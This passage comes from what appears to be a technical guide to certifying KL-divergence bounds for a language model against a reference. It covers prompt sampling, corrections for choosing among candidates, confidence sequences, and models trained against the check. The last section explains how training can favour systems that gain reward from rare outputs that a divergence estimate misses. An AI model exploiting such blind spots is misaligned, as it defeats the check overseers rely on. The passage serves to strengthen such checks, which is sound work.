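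How she spreads her outputs across prompts also matters. Amini and colleagues drew 4,000 outputs for each of 512 prompts, which suits their aim of measuring the noise at each prompt. But those two million outputs would count as only 512 draws in a certificate over prompts. The sample would have a 1% chance of missing a group that makes up 0.9% of all prompts. With 10,000 prompts and one output each, a group missed with the same 1% chance would make up only 0.046% of prompts.

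### What a per-prompt guarantee would take

For one fixed prompt, the developer draws 10,000 outputs and applies any of the bounds unchanged. For a list of 1,000 prompts, she does this for each prompt, with δ/1,000 in place of δ. That takes 10 million outputs, and for a prompt with a sample mean of 30, the bound from the sharper formula rises from 54 nats to 75.

She can't list every prompt a user could type, but she can certify nearly all prompts from her source by drawing 10,000 prompts and 10,000 outputs for each.

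1. She computes a limit on KL_x for each prompt, at a confidence high enough that all 10,000 limits hold together with probability 99.5%. For a prompt with a sample mean of 30, the limit is about 83 nats.
2. With probability 99.5%, at least one of the 10,000 prompts falls among the 0.053% with the highest divergence.
3. So with 99% confidence, at most 0.053% of prompts have a divergence above the largest of her limits.

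This requires 100 million outputs, or up to 100 billion tokens, and still leaves out one prompt in 1,900. A guarantee for every prompt has to come from how the system works, such as a rule that keeps p/q below a fixed number whatever the prompt.

### Choosing among candidates

A 99% bound holds for one system that the developer fixed before looking at the data. Developers usually have several candidates, though, and deploy one partly because its measured divergence is low. Prinster and colleagues warn about this selection effect for risk estimates in general, because picking the least conservative policy that still looks safe favours policies whose estimated risk is too low.

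The simplest correction is to compute each candidate's bound at δ/k, where k is the number of candidates. All k bounds then hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, so the bound for the one she picks holds however she picks it. The bounds depend on k only through ln(k/δ), so they increase little. With 20 candidates, the log term rises from 4.6 to 7.6. The bound that assumes a mean square of at most 2,000 rises from 31.4 to 31.7 nats, and the sharper formula under the cap rises from 54 to 64.

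The correction works only if each bound is valid by itself. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of the earlier system, which writes a string with a log ratio of 100,000 in one output out of 10,000, so that each version has a KL of 40 nats. Each sample of 10,000 outputs has a 37% chance of missing the string, and the chance that at least one of the 20 samples misses it is 99.99%. If the developer deploys the version with the lowest average, it will almost certainly be one whose sample missed the string, with an average near 30. The textbook limit would then be 30.2 without the correction and 30.3 at δ/20, both well below the true KL of 40.

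Drawing new data after choosing a candidate often takes fewer outputs than using the correction. She could draw 1,000 outputs from each of the 20 candidates, pick one, then draw 10,000 new outputs from it and compute its bound at the full δ. This takes 30,000 outputs, compared with 200,000 for drawing 10,000 from every candidate. It also works when the number of candidates is unlimited, for example when she tunes a temperature continuously.

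### Checking again as data arrive

The developer may also check the bound as outputs come in and stop when it drops below the value she needs. An ordinary 99% bound doesn't allow this, because its guarantee applies only at a sample size she fixes in advance. If she checks ten times, the probability that at least one of the bounds fails can be as high as 10%. If she kept checking forever, the textbook limit would eventually fall below the true KL with probability 1, for any P whose log ratios have a finite variance above zero.

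What she needs is a confidence sequence, a series of bounds U_1, U_2, U_3 and so on for which

Pr( U_n ≥ KL(P‖Q) for every n ) ≥ 1 − δ.

*Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains the difference by where "for every n" appears. In a confidence sequence, it is inside the probability statement, so the developer can stop at any time, for any reason, and her final bound still holds with 99% confidence.

One way to build a confidence sequence is to divide δ among the checks, giving the j-th check δ_j = δ/(j(j + 1)). These shares add up to at most δ however many checks there are. If she checks at 10,000 outputs and then each time the sample doubles, the tenth check comes at 5.12 million outputs, where ln(1/δ_j) is 9.3 instead of the 4.6 for a single check. She therefore needs about twice as many outputs for the same margin.

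The betting bound of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas needs no such adjustment, because its 1% failure probability covers all sample sizes at once. The 37.3-nat bound in the running example therefore stays valid even if we check it after every sample.

*Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) constructs confidence sequences for many other settings, including an empirical Bernstein bound. Their margins shrink to zero almost as fast as those of a bound for a fixed sample size. The extra factor is of order √(ln ln n), and √(ln ln n) is only about 1.6 at a million outputs. The law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far a running average strays from its mean, implies that no method can avoid this factor in the long run.

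Approximate confidence sequences rely on the central limit theorem, as the textbook limit does. *Confidence Horizons* stresses the distinction between these and sequences with an exact guarantee. The distinction matters for log ratios because an approximate sequence can fail whenever the sample misses a rare string.

This assumes that P stays the same while the data arrive. If the developer retrains the model, she has a new P and has to start a new sequence. To certify a year of weekly releases together at 99%, she would give each release δ/52, where δ = 0.01.

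### Systems trained against the check

Training can also introduce selection. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model until its estimated KL on a fixed set of 10,000 outputs, reweighted for each new version, drops below a target. Dividing δ by the number of versions she checked isn't enough, because training could have produced any of an enormous number of models and favored those with low estimated KL on these particular outputs. The KL values in a training log don't solve this either, because each comes from a different version of the model and usually from a few outputs.

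She has to freeze the model, draw fresh outputs from it and compute the bound once. If the cap is proven, the bound then holds for every P, including one trained to score as low as possible.

Fresh outputs solve only part of the problem when the method relies on a moment bound. She may have believed that the mean square of L+ is at most 2,000 because she thought nothing in training rewarded outputs with enormous log ratios. But training that rewards a low estimated KL along with another objective can favour systems that gain reward from outputs too rare to show up in the estimate. A string that appears in one output in 10,000 adds nothing to the penalty in most training batches, and the fresh sample may miss it too.
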